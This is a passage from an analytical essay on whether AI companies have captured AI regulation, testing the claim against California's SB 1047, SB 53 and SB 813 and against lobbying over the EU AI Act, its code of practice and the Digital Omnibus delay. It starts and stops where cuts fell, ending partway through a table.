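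Talk of safety can raise similar suspicions. Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge (2025), cited by Tran and colleagues, titled a paper *Anti-Regulatory AI: How “AI Safety” is Leveraged Against Regulatory Oversight*. Some of the interviews by Wei and colleagues suggest how this might work. Experts worried that companies were using voluntary safety commitments to set the agenda for regulation. An AI ethics researcher said that companies focus attention on generated text and images, and treat surveillance and military uses as someone else's responsibility.

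Safety language has also led to more oversight. California and New York turned voluntary safety frameworks into legal duties. To show that the labs' safety talk had captured these laws, a critic would need evidence that legislators would have passed stronger laws without it.

### Hauser's argument

Jeff Hauser of the Revolving Door Project would subject AI companies to regulation but keep them from writing it, whether or not anyone can prove capture. In Chalfant's feature, he starts from the idea, which he associates with the economist Milton Friedman, that corporations exist only to enrich their shareholders. Once that idea became pervasive, he argues, nobody had reason to believe American companies that claimed to be patriotic or public-spirited. He thinks this applies even more strongly to AI companies, because their largest shareholders are often foreign sovereign wealth funds or authoritarian-minded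 oligarchs and because the companies say their technology will reorder all of human existence.

Hauser is proposing a precaution against capture. The argument establishes only a motive, which wouldn't be enough to prove capture. A judge who owns shares in a company shouldn't hear its case, even if nobody can show that the judge would rule unfairly. On this view, a lab's conflict of interest is reason enough to keep it from writing the law that will govern it.

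If labs know things that emerge only when their engineers work on the text, a government that took this precaution would miss them. The precaution also leaves a large gap, because Hauser would still let companies supply information. The experts named agenda-setting and information management among the main channels of influence, and companies can use both without drafting any text. A government that followed his rule would still need sources of facts other than the companies.

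### When the public also gains

Defenders of the labs can reply, and Wei and colleagues agree, that a company hasn't captured officials when it persuades them to adopt a policy that is good for the public. But showing that a law does more good than harm doesn't rule out capture, because the law may still be worse than it would have been without the industry's pressure. Carpenter and Moss call this weak capture.

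Suppose a legislature wants to reduce the risk of catastrophe at a reasonable cost, and its draft bill requires annual outside audits. The three-part test would distinguish the following cases.

| What happens to the draft | Did it move away from the public interest? | Did the labs cause the move? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lab points out that partners could run its model without safety filters, and legislators use its wording to close the gap | No | There was no such move | Influence without capture |
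| Labs say audits are impossible, although one already has them, and the sponsor removes the requirement to win their support | Yes | Yes | Evidence of capture, probably weak if the rest of the law still helps |
| The sponsor removes audits because there are too few qualified auditors, and labs had also lobbied for this | Unclear | Unclear | Capture not proven |
| A governor demands the removal of audits to save public money, and labs had not asked for it | Possibly | No | Not capture, even if the labs benefit |

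In the first case, a lab wrote part of the law and the public gained, while in the second, the labs might not have written anything. Knowing who wrote a law is therefore a poor way to identify capture, although it can help show who caused a change.

One deleted clause wouldn't fully meet Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture, which requires industry to redirect policy consistently or repeatedly. They also think weakening a rule through elected legislators is less likely to count as capture than weakening it inside an agency, because voters can hold legislators responsible. That makes capture harder to prove for AI, because legislatures have written most of the American rules so far. But voters can hold legislators responsible only if they can find out what the companies asked for.

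The third part of the test is especially hard to meet when lobbying is private, which favors companies that leave few records. Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard may miss some real cases, and they prefer this to the usual habit of seeing capture everywhere. But they recognize that citizens and policymakers nearly always have to act on inconclusive evidence. A legislator can therefore refuse a lab's draft, or ask for a second opinion on it, without first proving capture.

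## The case that strict AI law protects the incumbents

Most critics of regulatory capture want officials to keep AI companies from influencing the text of the law. Some free-market critics think this wouldn't solve the problem, because a strict law can protect the leading labs from competition no matter who writes it. They want government to regulate less, or to leave more of the work to courts and private institutions.

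### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle gave this argument its best-known form in 1983. He observed that two groups supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists backed them on moral grounds, while bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, gained a day each week without legal competition. The groups didn't need to cooperate, since the Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass a law that also suited the bootleggers.

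The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, applies the idea to AI, with safety advocates as the Baptists and established developers as the bootleggers. It accepts that many advocates are sincere, but argues that they change what lawmakers see as the problem, and that industry lobbyists can shape the resulting rules in their clients' favor.

Unlike bootleggers, an AI lab would have to obey the law that benefits it. The theory of raising rivals' costs explains why a company might still want such a law. Suppose a rule adds $1 to a large firm's cost of serving each customer and $4 to a small competitor's. If the small firm raises its price by $3, the large one can raise its own by $2 without becoming less competitive, and it earns an extra dollar on each sale. The large firm may gain more if the small one leaves the market or never enters it.

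R Street suggests that the labs may accept some regulation now to avoid harsher rules later, or may want protection from competition, which it thinks is the stronger motive. It cites research finding that the technical lead has passed among five or six companies, with another ten close behind, and says that quality-adjusted prices have fallen by about 80 percent since 2023. Established companies also already have lobbyists, which future founders lack.

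These are reasons to expect incumbents to seek protection. R Street doesn't identify an AI law that they obtained this way.

### The accusations against the labs

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture. He was responding on X to an essay by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, and blamed the company for a wave of state regulation that he said was hurting startups. Sacks had a stake in the dispute because the administration he advised wanted to curb state AI laws.

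Amodei answered that many of Anthropic's customers were startups, so it would make no sense for the company to harm them. He also pointed out that SB 53, which Anthropic had supported, exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue. His first point is only a partial answer, because it covers startups that build products on Anthropic's models but not those that compete with it by training their own frontier models. The exemption is better evidence, because a lab trying to burden small competitors would have little reason to support exempting them.

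Defenders of open models make a related accusation. In 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of trying to capture AI regulation, which he feared would end open AI development. Meta was releasing its own models openly at the time, so it also had a commercial interest in the outcome.

The argument that strict law favors closed labs over open models applies even when the open-model developer is large. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) notes that developers who release a model's weights often can't monitor how people use it, and that anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards, frequently at little cost. A rule that every developer must monitor use would cost a closed lab some money but could make open release impossible. Exempting companies below a revenue threshold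 wouldn't help one as large as Meta. However, the same facts give legislators a safety reason for such a rule, so its effect on open models wouldn't prove that closed labs had captured the legislators.

### An illustration of compliance costs

Small firms suffer most when a rule costs every company the same amount. In a hypothetical example, a law costs each developer it covers $5 million a year for auditors, lawyers and reports.

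| Yearly revenue | Cost as a share of revenue, with no exemption | Cost if the law starts at $500 million in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 25% | Nothing |
| $500 million | 1% | $5 million, once revenue passes the threshold |
| $20 billion | 0.025% | $5 million |

Relative to revenue, the smallest firm's burden would be a thousand times the largest firm's without an exemption, but the exemption removes it entirely. SB 53 is a little less generous because smaller frontier developers still have some duties.

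The exemption creates a smaller problem at the cutoff. A firm that grew from $498 million to $502 million in revenue would take in $4 million more but face $5 million in new costs, so it might delay some sales until it could grow well past the threshold. But a cost of 1 percent of revenue is unlikely to keep a serious competitor out of a business where training one model can cost far more than $5 million.

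Delay could hurt newcomers more than paperwork does. If a law makes every developer wait three months for approval, an established lab can keep selling its previous model, while a startup whose only model is awaiting approval earns nothing from it.

Thresholds based on computing power also go out of date. Ball warns that because the frontier moves so quickly, a fixed threshold will eventually cover smaller firms that may be unable to comply. He would regulate companies instead of individual models, which would also bring companies' internal models and research practices under the rules. SB 53's revenue test partly avoids the problem he describes.

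### What the labs have lobbied for

The leading labs have often opposed strict AI law, though one would expect them to ask for it if it protected them. In 2024 OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047. PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill* reports that the company said the bill would limit innovation and that the issue belonged at the federal level. A year later, OpenAI (2025) publicly warned Newsom that a patchwork of state rules could slow innovation without making AI safer. This opposition suggests that OpenAI was not trying to use state law to burden its competitors.

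Supporters of the thesis can reply that a lab may dislike regulation in general and still prefer the kinds that favor established companies. Licensing, which Altman requested in 2023, is the clearest example. A licensing agency can keep a newcomer's model off the market, and companies that already have licenses may help write the tests.

Rules that recognize existing safety frameworks can also protect incumbents, though more mildly. In OpenAI's letter to Newsom, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (2025), Lehane asked for federal and international frameworks to count towards compliance with state law. This would save work for a lab that had already joined a framework, while a newcomer would have to join one or meet the state's requirements separately.

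Preemption is harder to classify. A national rule may help small companies most, since they are least able to track fifty sets of requirements. A national rule would favor incumbents if they had more influence in Congress than in the states, because states could no longer correct a rule that suited them. Preemption can also benefit the whole industry at the public's expense without giving large companies an advantage over small ones.

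These replies could make the thesis impossible to refute if critics count both support for a rule and opposition to it as evidence of capture. A more useful test is which companies a rule would burden. The plans that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google published in June 2026 focus on the largest or most advanced developers. OpenAI and Anthropic also supported Illinois's SB 315, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). The Illinois bill requires annual outside audits only for frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

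This is poor evidence of a plan to crush startups. Proposals such as Hassabis's fit the thesis better, because a new company that reached the frontier would eventually have to take a test its competitors had helped design.

### Courts and private rules

*Law Proofing the Future* argues that legislators should mostly leave AI to general law. Courts can already order compensation for injuries, enforce contracts and punish fraud, and they can develop these rules case by case. A premature AI statute could lock in early designs and entrench the companies that helped shape it. Cumbersome rulemaking procedures could then make its mistakes hard to correct.

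The weakness of this approach is that courts usually award compensation after someone has been hurt. Fear of a lawsuit can make a company careful, but not if the possible damage exceeds everything the company owns. A lab whose model contributed to a pandemic could pay for only a small part of the harm.

R Street prefers what it calls private ordering, in which industry bodies, insurers and other private organizations compete to set and enforce rules. An insurer, for example, could charge more to cover a developer with poor safeguards. R Street thinks that these organizations know more about particular uses of AI than a central regulator would and that government rules crowd them out.

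Ball would keep competition among private regulators but have government authorize and supervise them. Developers could choose whether to join. A private regulator would check that those who joined met a heightened standard of care, and the law would then protect them from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Government could authorize several regulators, which would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking compliance. Ball thinks nobody yet knows which approach is best, so he wants to try several.

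The protection would cover claims for injuries and damaged property, but not violations of civil rights or consumer protection law. Ball differs here from *Law Proofing the Future*, which relies on the injury lawsuits he would limit in return for oversight.

### California's SB 813

California's SB 813 originally included a similar bargain, which was later dropped. In the first version, the attorney general would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI models and applications. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) called the protection from damages that came with certification "near total immunity". It gave the example of a company that notices serious safety problems in certified self-driving software but puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue that company or the developer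 unless the misconduct was intentional.

Ball's proposal was narrower, since it protected developers only from claims over misuse by customers. Fathom sponsored the bill. Ball was a fellow there when he published his framework, though he wrote that the views were his own. Fathom told the committee that it was one of only a handful of organizations likely to qualify as private regulators. Yandle's theory applies here too, since an organization can sincerely believe in private regulation and also hope to get work from it.

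The trade association TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the first version of SB 813 despite its offer of immunity, partly because it gave companies too small a role in the private regulators. Consumer lawyers and advocacy groups opposed the immunity itself. Legislators gradually reduced the legal value of certification, as the committee reports and the successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show.

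| Version | Who designates the private organizations | What certification or an audit does in a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | The attorney general | Blocks injury and property claims except for intentional misconduct |
| April 2025 amendments | The attorney general | Creates a presumption that the developer took due care, which other evidence can overcome |
| July 2026 amendments | A state agency, using criteria from a new standards commission | Counts as relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case |
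| Signed September 9, 2026 | The Government Operations Agency | Counts as relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case |

Gizmodo's *Newsom Signs AI Industry-Approved AI Regulation Bills Into Law in California* reports that the law creates the standards commission, but legislators had already removed the commission from the bill. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency has until January 1, 2028, to set the criteria for "independent verification organizations". It must convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The labs will therefore help shape the criteria, but the agency will decide them.

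No developer has to hire a verifier. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes the law as a voluntary framework that takes effect on January 1.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed SB 813 and its companion, AB 1405, according to Gizmodo. Supporting SB 813 placed little burden on them, since the law doesn't require them to do anything. But they supported it after legislators had removed the special protection from lawsuits. The July committee report lists Fathom, the philanthropic group Omidyar Network and the Alliance for Secure AI among the supporters. TechNet still opposed the bill because it would add to a patchwork of state standards, and the Chamber of Commerce wanted further changes.

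### The auditor registry

AB 1405 regulates the auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the Government Operations Agency must open a public registry by January 1, 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. SB 813 uses that term for audits of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law.

Registered auditors must avoid conflicts of interest, and they may not seek or accept a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier version also barred them from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards, but legislators dropped that rule. People can report misconduct to the agency, which can investigate, remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general.

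The registry could protect incumbents in auditing. Licensed accountants and accounting firms can qualify for exemptions from some reporting and independence rules, while a new firm of AI specialists would have to meet all of them. The exemptions may just prevent duplication, since accountants already answer to their own licensing board, which must investigate when the agency finds a violation. But if accounting firms get most of the work despite having less technical expertise, critics who say regulation protects incumbents will have a better example than SB 53.

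### Whether private regulators would compete on leniency

The Senate Judiciary Committee warned that private regulators competing for developers as clients could start a "race to the bottom" by lowering their standards. Under the first version of SB 813, the only penalty for a lenient regulator was losing its designation, and the committee doubted that the attorney general could monitor every regulator.

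R Street expects the market to correct this because users and developers would stop trusting a private regulator that approved unsafe models and would go elsewhere. R Street cites credit-rating agencies as private organizations that already provide such services, but their history also supports the committee. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the companies that issued mortgage securities paid the agencies to rate them, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later failed. The agencies' reputations suffered only after investors had lost their money.

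Competition between regulators to be lenient is most dangerous when every certificate brings the same legal benefit. Under the first version of SB 813, a developer would have had the same immunity whether its regulator was strict or lax, so it would have had good reason to choose a lax one. Ball says his framework includes safeguards against a race to the bottom. Those safeguards would have to be strong, because his plan also rewards certification with legal protection.

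The enacted law lets a developer pay its verifier at market rates but forbids making the payment depend on the result. A developer could still switch to a more lenient verifier the next year, but it would gain less than under the original bill because a court can consider how good the audit was. Without the promise of immunity, developers also have less reason to hire a verifier.

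## Did company lobbying change Europe's AI rules?

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the law entered into force in August 2024. In between, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, drew up their own versions and negotiated a final text with the Commission in closed meetings called trilogues. Journalists and campaign groups have since obtained some of the papers that companies sent to officials, so outsiders can compare the companies' requests with later drafts. A change that followed a request may have had other causes, such as pressure from governments or a sound technical objection, and critics must address these to show that the request caused the change.

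The original proposal sorted AI by use. It would have banned a few uses, put strict duties on "high-risk" ones in fields such as hiring and education, and left most others alone. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that legislators added general-purpose AI only late in the process. They then had to decide whether the main duties should fall on the developer of a model with many possible uses or on the company that applies it to a risky task.

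### What OpenAI asked for in 2022

In June 2022 three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in Brussels and said they were worried that general-purpose systems would count as high-risk by default. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, reported on the meeting and on a seven-page paper that the company sent to officials that September. TIME had obtained the documents through freedom of information requests. In the paper, OpenAI asked for four changes:

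- **Misuse.** The Council's draft exempted a general-purpose system from high-risk status if its developer ruled out high-risk uses, but withdrew the exemption if the developer had reason to expect misuse. OpenAI said this would encourage developers not to look for misuse. It wanted to exempt those that ruled out high-risk uses, checked regularly for misuse and took reasonable steps against it.
- **Human-like text.** An amendment in Parliament would have made a system high-risk if people could mistake its text for human writing. OpenAI wanted to rely on the Act's labeling rules instead.
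- **Safety updates.** Developers would have needed a new assessment after any "substantial modification" of a high-risk system. OpenAI wanted to exempt safety improvements that nobody expected to cause harm.
- **Schools and jobs.** OpenAI wanted the high-risk list to cover systems that materially affect a person's opportunities, but not those that help people write job descriptions or exam questions.

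The company accepted that systems should count as high-risk if they make hiring decisions or provide the main input to them. It also supported a fast procedure for adding new uses to the high-risk list.

The text Parliament approved in June 2023 didn't treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk, and it omitted the amendment on human-like text. Developers of "foundation models" got fewer duties, including risk assessments and disclosures about copyrighted training data. Parliament had also added an exemption for systems that merely assist human decisions, which Daniel Leufer of the advocacy group Access Now said "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI". "They got what they asked for," Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights told Perrigo.

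OpenAI's spokesperson said policymakers had requested the paper, and that it described the company's approach to releasing its systems and commented on the draft based on that experience. The company also said it had supported the separate category for foundation models.

The order of events makes it doubtful that the paper was decisive. In late 2022, after OpenAI had sent it, the Council proposed applying some high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems, though it left the difficult details to the Commission. In March 2023 Parliament's two lead negotiators proposed high-risk status for systems that write complex text without human oversight, such as ChatGPT. Axel Voss, a center-right member, objected that this would cover many harmless activities. *Byte by byte* (2023), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 67 meetings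 on AI between lobbyists and members of Parliament that month, including four with OpenAI. By June the proposal had been dropped. The lobbying in March may have mattered more than the paper, but Voss's objection may have mattered too.

Google and Microsoft had also argued that the strictest duties belonged with whoever applied a model to a risky use. BSA's *A Balanced Approach to General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* set out trade associations' response to an earlier Council proposal, from May 2022. The US government warned that requiring every general-purpose developer to manage high-risk uses would be "in some cases impossible", as Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022) records.

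For the three-part capture test, we can assume that the public interest is to prevent serious harm to health, safety and rights without burdening harmless uses. The amendment on human-like text would have put a system that writes greeting cards in the same category as one that selects job applicants, so dropping the amendment probably served that interest. OpenAI was also right that a rule shouldn't penalize developers for looking for misuse.

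The exemption for systems that assist human decisions is more worrying, because software that ranks applicants for a recruiter can determine who gets an interview. But OpenAI's proposed wording kept "screening or filtering applications" on the high-risk list. If the exemption covers such software, it goes further than the company's paper did. The 2022 episode therefore shows influence at most, and there is little evidence of regulatory capture.

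### The negotiations of autumn 2023

Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter observe in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (2024) that ChatGPT's success had surprised EU legislators. Companies now faced duties on the AI models themselves. Parliament wanted developers to account to regulators for foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. Corporate Europe Observatory found that 84 of the 97 meetings senior Commission officials had held on AI so far in 2023 were with companies and trade associations. Meta sent governments a 134-page table comparing the three EU institutions' versions of the Act, with its own preferred wording in a fourth column.

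Negotiators reached a deal in December after 36 hours of talks. All developers of general-purpose models must meet documentation and copyright requirements, and developers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate those models, test them against deliberate attacks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity (*LAAF*, 2026). The companies and their allies got some of what they lobbied for, but not all.

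| Request in 2023 | Who made it | Result in the final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Regulate only the most capable models | Microsoft | Partly granted: the most capable models carry extra duties, but the others carry some |
| Reject a special tier for the most capable models | Google | Refused |
| Remove the duty to disclose copyrighted training material | Google and Microsoft | Largely refused: developers must publish a summary of their training data |
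| Narrow or drop reporting on environmental impact | Google, Meta and Microsoft | Partly granted: developers must keep records of energy consumption |
| Let companies decide privately that a system isn't high-risk | Microsoft | Partly granted: companies make the judgment, but must register the system |
| Put foundation models under codes of conduct, with no sanctions at first | France, Germany and Italy | Mostly refused: the duties are law, though companies can use a code to show compliance |

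The first row shows how a match can mislead. In a paper dated October 13, Microsoft asked for a focus on the most capable models. Four days later, the press reported that negotiators were considering a special tier for them. Corporate Europe Observatory takes this as a sign that Microsoft had inside knowledge of the talks. If so, the company was adapting its request to a change already under way.

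France, Germany and Italy made the last request on November 18. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* calls their paper a U-turn. The three governments wanted developers to publish technical information about their models under a code of conduct, and authorities to impose sanctions only after repeated breaches. The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation* reports that the commitments would have bound any company that signed up. An unnamed Parliament official called the paper "a declaration of war", according to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023).

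Two startups had lobbied for lighter rules. France's Mistral employed Cédric O, a former minister for digital affairs, as its main lobbyist. He wrote that Parliament's rules would in effect prohibit European language models, although in 2022, as a minister, he had said "we need more regulation". Germany's Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023. In its lobbying papers, the company argued for regulating applications instead of models, and Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) reports that the German government took up this argument.

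The same account quotes Stanislas Polu, founder of another French startup, who attended a dinner with President Macron and Mistral. Polu wrote afterward that for the first time in his life he had said something one week and seen the head of state make an announcement based on it the next. Participants rarely claim such a direct effect, though Polu doesn't name a clause of the AI Act in this remark.

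The governments also had their own reasons. Macron wanted a French AI industry, and Germany's economy minister said Europe's competitiveness depended on developing AI at home. If European AI companies are part of the public interest, a government could weigh their survival against stricter rules without being captured by them. Mistral's partnership with Microsoft, announced in February 2024, weakened the argument about independence from American companies. Some members of Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had acted as a front for Microsoft's lobbying, but a later business deal doesn't prove that it had.

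Whether the final Act was a retreat depends on what it is compared with. It contains more rules on frontier models than the 2021 proposal and backs them with fines, which the three governments had not wanted. But according to Corporate Europe Observatory, it dropped most of the binding obligations in Parliament's text, including checks on fundamental rights. The group also complained that GPT-4 was then the only model above the threshold for systemic risk. Many other models have since crossed it, so that complaint no longer holds.

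The loss of the rights checks meets the first two parts of the capture test if we accept Parliament's view of the public interest. The startups plausibly influenced France and Germany, which could meet the third part. Mistral's chief executive called the final Act "perfectly manageable", but that shows only that the company could accept the outcome. A finding of weak capture is reasonable, though there is some doubt about how much the governments would have conceded to Parliament without the startups' lobbying.

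### Access to the code of practice

The AI Office chose 13 experts to chair the drafting of the code of practice. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists the absence of financial interests among the criteria for selecting them. The chairs consulted nearly 1,000 participants and also met model developers in separate workshops.

Campaigners said this arrangement favored the companies. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, written with the German group LobbyControl, reports that 15 American companies were on the list for the developers' workshops, nearly half of the total. Other organizations attended working groups and large plenary sessions, where they submitted questions in advance through an online tool and voted for the ones they wanted answered. They couldn't unmute or use a chat. Sources told the investigators that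 the AI Office didn't distribute minutes of the developers' workshops, although it had committed to do so. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft.

Google made the opposite complaint, that other participants "heavily outweighed" model developers. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reports that a Commission spokesperson denied any "structural favouring" and said everyone had "the same opportunity to engage in the process through the same channels". The claim about equal opportunity is hard to reconcile with the European Commission's own description of the workshops, which it offered to developers "in addition to their Plenary participation". A better defense is that the code was mainly for developers. The Act gives them the leading role in drafting such codes and other groups a supporting one. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain called the arrangement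 a possible compromise, since the Act didn't require the AI Office to include civil society at all.

The formal process also favored participants with more staff. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) notes that some people who praised the process as inclusive still saw its speed and technical demands as barriers. A large company could assign several specialists to a draft, while many nonprofits relied on one or two people to follow everything. Near the end of the drafting, Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* alleged that a few leading American companies had also been given private meetings and exclusive access to the latest text.

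The Commission had also hired two consultancies, Wavestone and Intellera, and a think tank, the Centre for European Policy Studies, to support the AI Office. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reported that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl planned to complain to the European Ombudsman about the consultancies' ties to model developers. Wavestone had won a Microsoft partner award in 2024, and Intellera belonged to Accenture, which sells generative AI services. Insiders said the contractors organized meetings and reviewed or summarized written comments. Summarizing comments can affect which points the drafters notice, but nobody has identified a passage that changed for this reason.

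### What changed between the drafts

The change that most closely matched a company request concerned discrimination. The second draft, published in December 2024, listed "large-scale, illegal discrimination" among the systemic risks that developers had to assess. Google and Microsoft, in identical words, asked the chairs to move it to a list of optional risks. The chairs did so in the third draft, in March 2025. Developers would have to consider it only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's most advanced capabilities.

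The copyright chapter moved in the same direction. Developers had objected to a duty to carry out "copyright due diligence" on data they got from others, and the third draft required only reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information. A ban on uses of the model that infringe copyright became a duty to make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of infringing output.

The companies argued that the second draft went beyond the AI Act. The objection was legitimate in principle, because a code that explains a law shouldn't add duties to it. There was also a practical argument for moving discrimination, since whether a model discriminates illegally often depends on how a bank or employer uses it. But the developer can test for bias before any customer builds on the model, and is often the only party able to change it.

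The timing and identical wording make it quite plausible that companies influenced the third draft, but they don't show how much. The chairs received 336 submissions on the second draft, and the US government was also pressing the Commission. Companies could refuse to sign, which gave the drafters a reason to accommodate them even if the drafters disagreed with their objection. If the chairs moved discrimination to the optional list to win signatures, and not because they thought the Act required it, that would be evidence of capture.

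The third draft was not final, however. Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, said that he and his colleagues had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright in the final code. He also said that "model providers obtained important concessions", according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. A critic who relies on the third draft may therefore count losses that the final version partly reversed.

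*Regulating AI Agents* reports that 24 developers had signed the code by early 2026. Meta, which had called the second draft "regulatory overreach", still refused. Its refusal suggests that the code kept requirements Meta didn't want, and that companies didn't get everything they asked for.

The code may have weakened a duty that legislators had already passed, but this is still in dispute. In February 2026 the European Ombudswoman opened an inquiry after a member of Parliament complained that the code exempts developers in some circumstances from the Act's duty to keep energy-use information up to date, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies*. Google, Microsoft and Meta had opposed broader environmental reporting in 2023, but that does not show that they influenced the exemption.

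### The delay of the high-risk rules

In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the strict duties on high-risk uses, as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The final AI amendments took effect on July 27, 2026, days before the first of those duties would have applied.

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
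| Systems built into regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

The official reason was that companies lacked the technical standards they needed to comply. The standards, which the Commission had requested from European standards bodies in 2023, weren't ready, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). The Commission first proposed to start the duties six or twelve months after it confirmed that standards or similar tools were available, according to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026). Legislators chose fixed dates instead, which give companies certainty but mean the duties won't start sooner if the standards arrive early.

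Several parties had wanted relief from the rules. From October 2024 onwards, European leaders asked for simpler rules, citing competitiveness, according to the Council's announcement in EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*. In April 2025 the US government's mission to the EU pushed to pause the Act's implementation, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by Corporate Europe Observatory. Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that businesses were concerned about the August 2026 deadline because standards and guidelines were missing.

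Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026) compares the proposals with industry papers and reports that the digital industry's annual lobbying spending rose from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million. In one of its examples, Google asked the German government in August 2025 to let companies refuse people's requests for their personal data if answering would take disproportionate effort, and the Commission later proposed letting companies refuse abusive requests. Both changes would limit people's access to their data, but on different grounds. The analysis also attributes a proposal to loosen the rules on automated decisions more to insurers than to technology companies. These examples concern the wider package and don't prove that AI labs obtained the delay.

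The delay also mattered less to the labs than to employers, banks and makers of regulated products, because it left the duties on general-purpose models in place. Not every amendment loosened the law. Legislators banned AI systems that create sexual images of real people without consent, and cut the extra time developers had to make AI-generated content identifiable, from six months to three.

Applying the capture test here requires estimating how much the delay harmed the public. Starting on time would have protected job applicants and others sooner, but companies would have had to guess what compliance meant. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* criticizes the Commission for advancing the package without a comprehensive assessment of its effects and for relying on one-sided estimates of savings. Without that assessment, it's hard to tell whether a delay of this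 length served the public.

Late standards are a plausible alternative explanation for the delay, but industry may have influenced the standards too. In 2023 an anonymous participant in standard-setting told Corporate Europe Observatory that large technology companies had enough staff and money to lead the work, and that paid consultants didn't have to reveal their clients. The participant accused the companies of weakening the standards, not of delaying them. Evidence that companies had deliberately delayed the standards and then used the delay to postpone the law would make a much stronger case for regulatory capture.

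The Commission had also wanted to delete the requirement that companies register AI systems they judge not to be high-risk. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* reports that the final deal didn't fully remove it. Without registration, regulators would have had trouble finding companies that had wrongly exempted themselves.

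## How US state laws changed on the way to signature

Comparing versions of a state bill shows which clauses were removed, but it is harder to find out why. The reasons are unusually well documented for California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on catastrophic risks from AI. Anthropic sent legislators an itemized list of the changes it wanted, and the bill's author said publicly that he had acted on the company's concerns.

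### Anthropic's requests on SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener's bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing to train. It would have required their developers to write a "safety and security protocol", much like today's safety frameworks, and to be able to shut a model down completely. Cloud companies would have had to check who was buying large amounts of computing power. A new Frontier Model Division would have overseen developers, and the state could have sued them for inadequate precautions even before any harm occurred.

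Anthropic (2024) objected mainly to that last power. In a July letter to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, the company argued that the best precautions were still being researched. Its own leaders had spent months writing a safety policy, and applying it to one product launch still uncovered many ambiguities. Anthropic wanted each developer to choose the contents of its protocol. Under its proposal, the state would punish developers that had no protocol, ignored it or lied about it, and could step in if a catastrophe was imminent. If a catastrophe happened, a developer whose poor protocol had contributed to it would share liability, even if someone else had misused the model.

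Legislators amended SB 1047 in August. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* lists the changes for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which backed the bill. The last column of the table shows how SB 53, the bill's successor, dealt with the same points in 2025.

| Anthropic's request in July 2024 | SB 1047 after the August amendments | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Before any harm, punish only missing, ignored or false protocols and imminent catastrophic risks | Mostly granted: fines only for actual harm or imminent danger, but the attorney general could still seek court orders | Fines for missing reports, false statements and breaches of a developer's own framework |
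| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Granted, but an existing agency took over its main tasks and a supervisory board remained | No new regulator |
| Consider the quality of a developer's protocol when deciding liability for a catastrophe | Granted | No such rule |
| Drop a rule on uniform prices for computing and AI models | Granted | No such rule |
| Drop cloud companies' duty to check their customers | Refused | No such duty |
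| Allow 15 days instead of 72 hours to report incidents | Refused | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |

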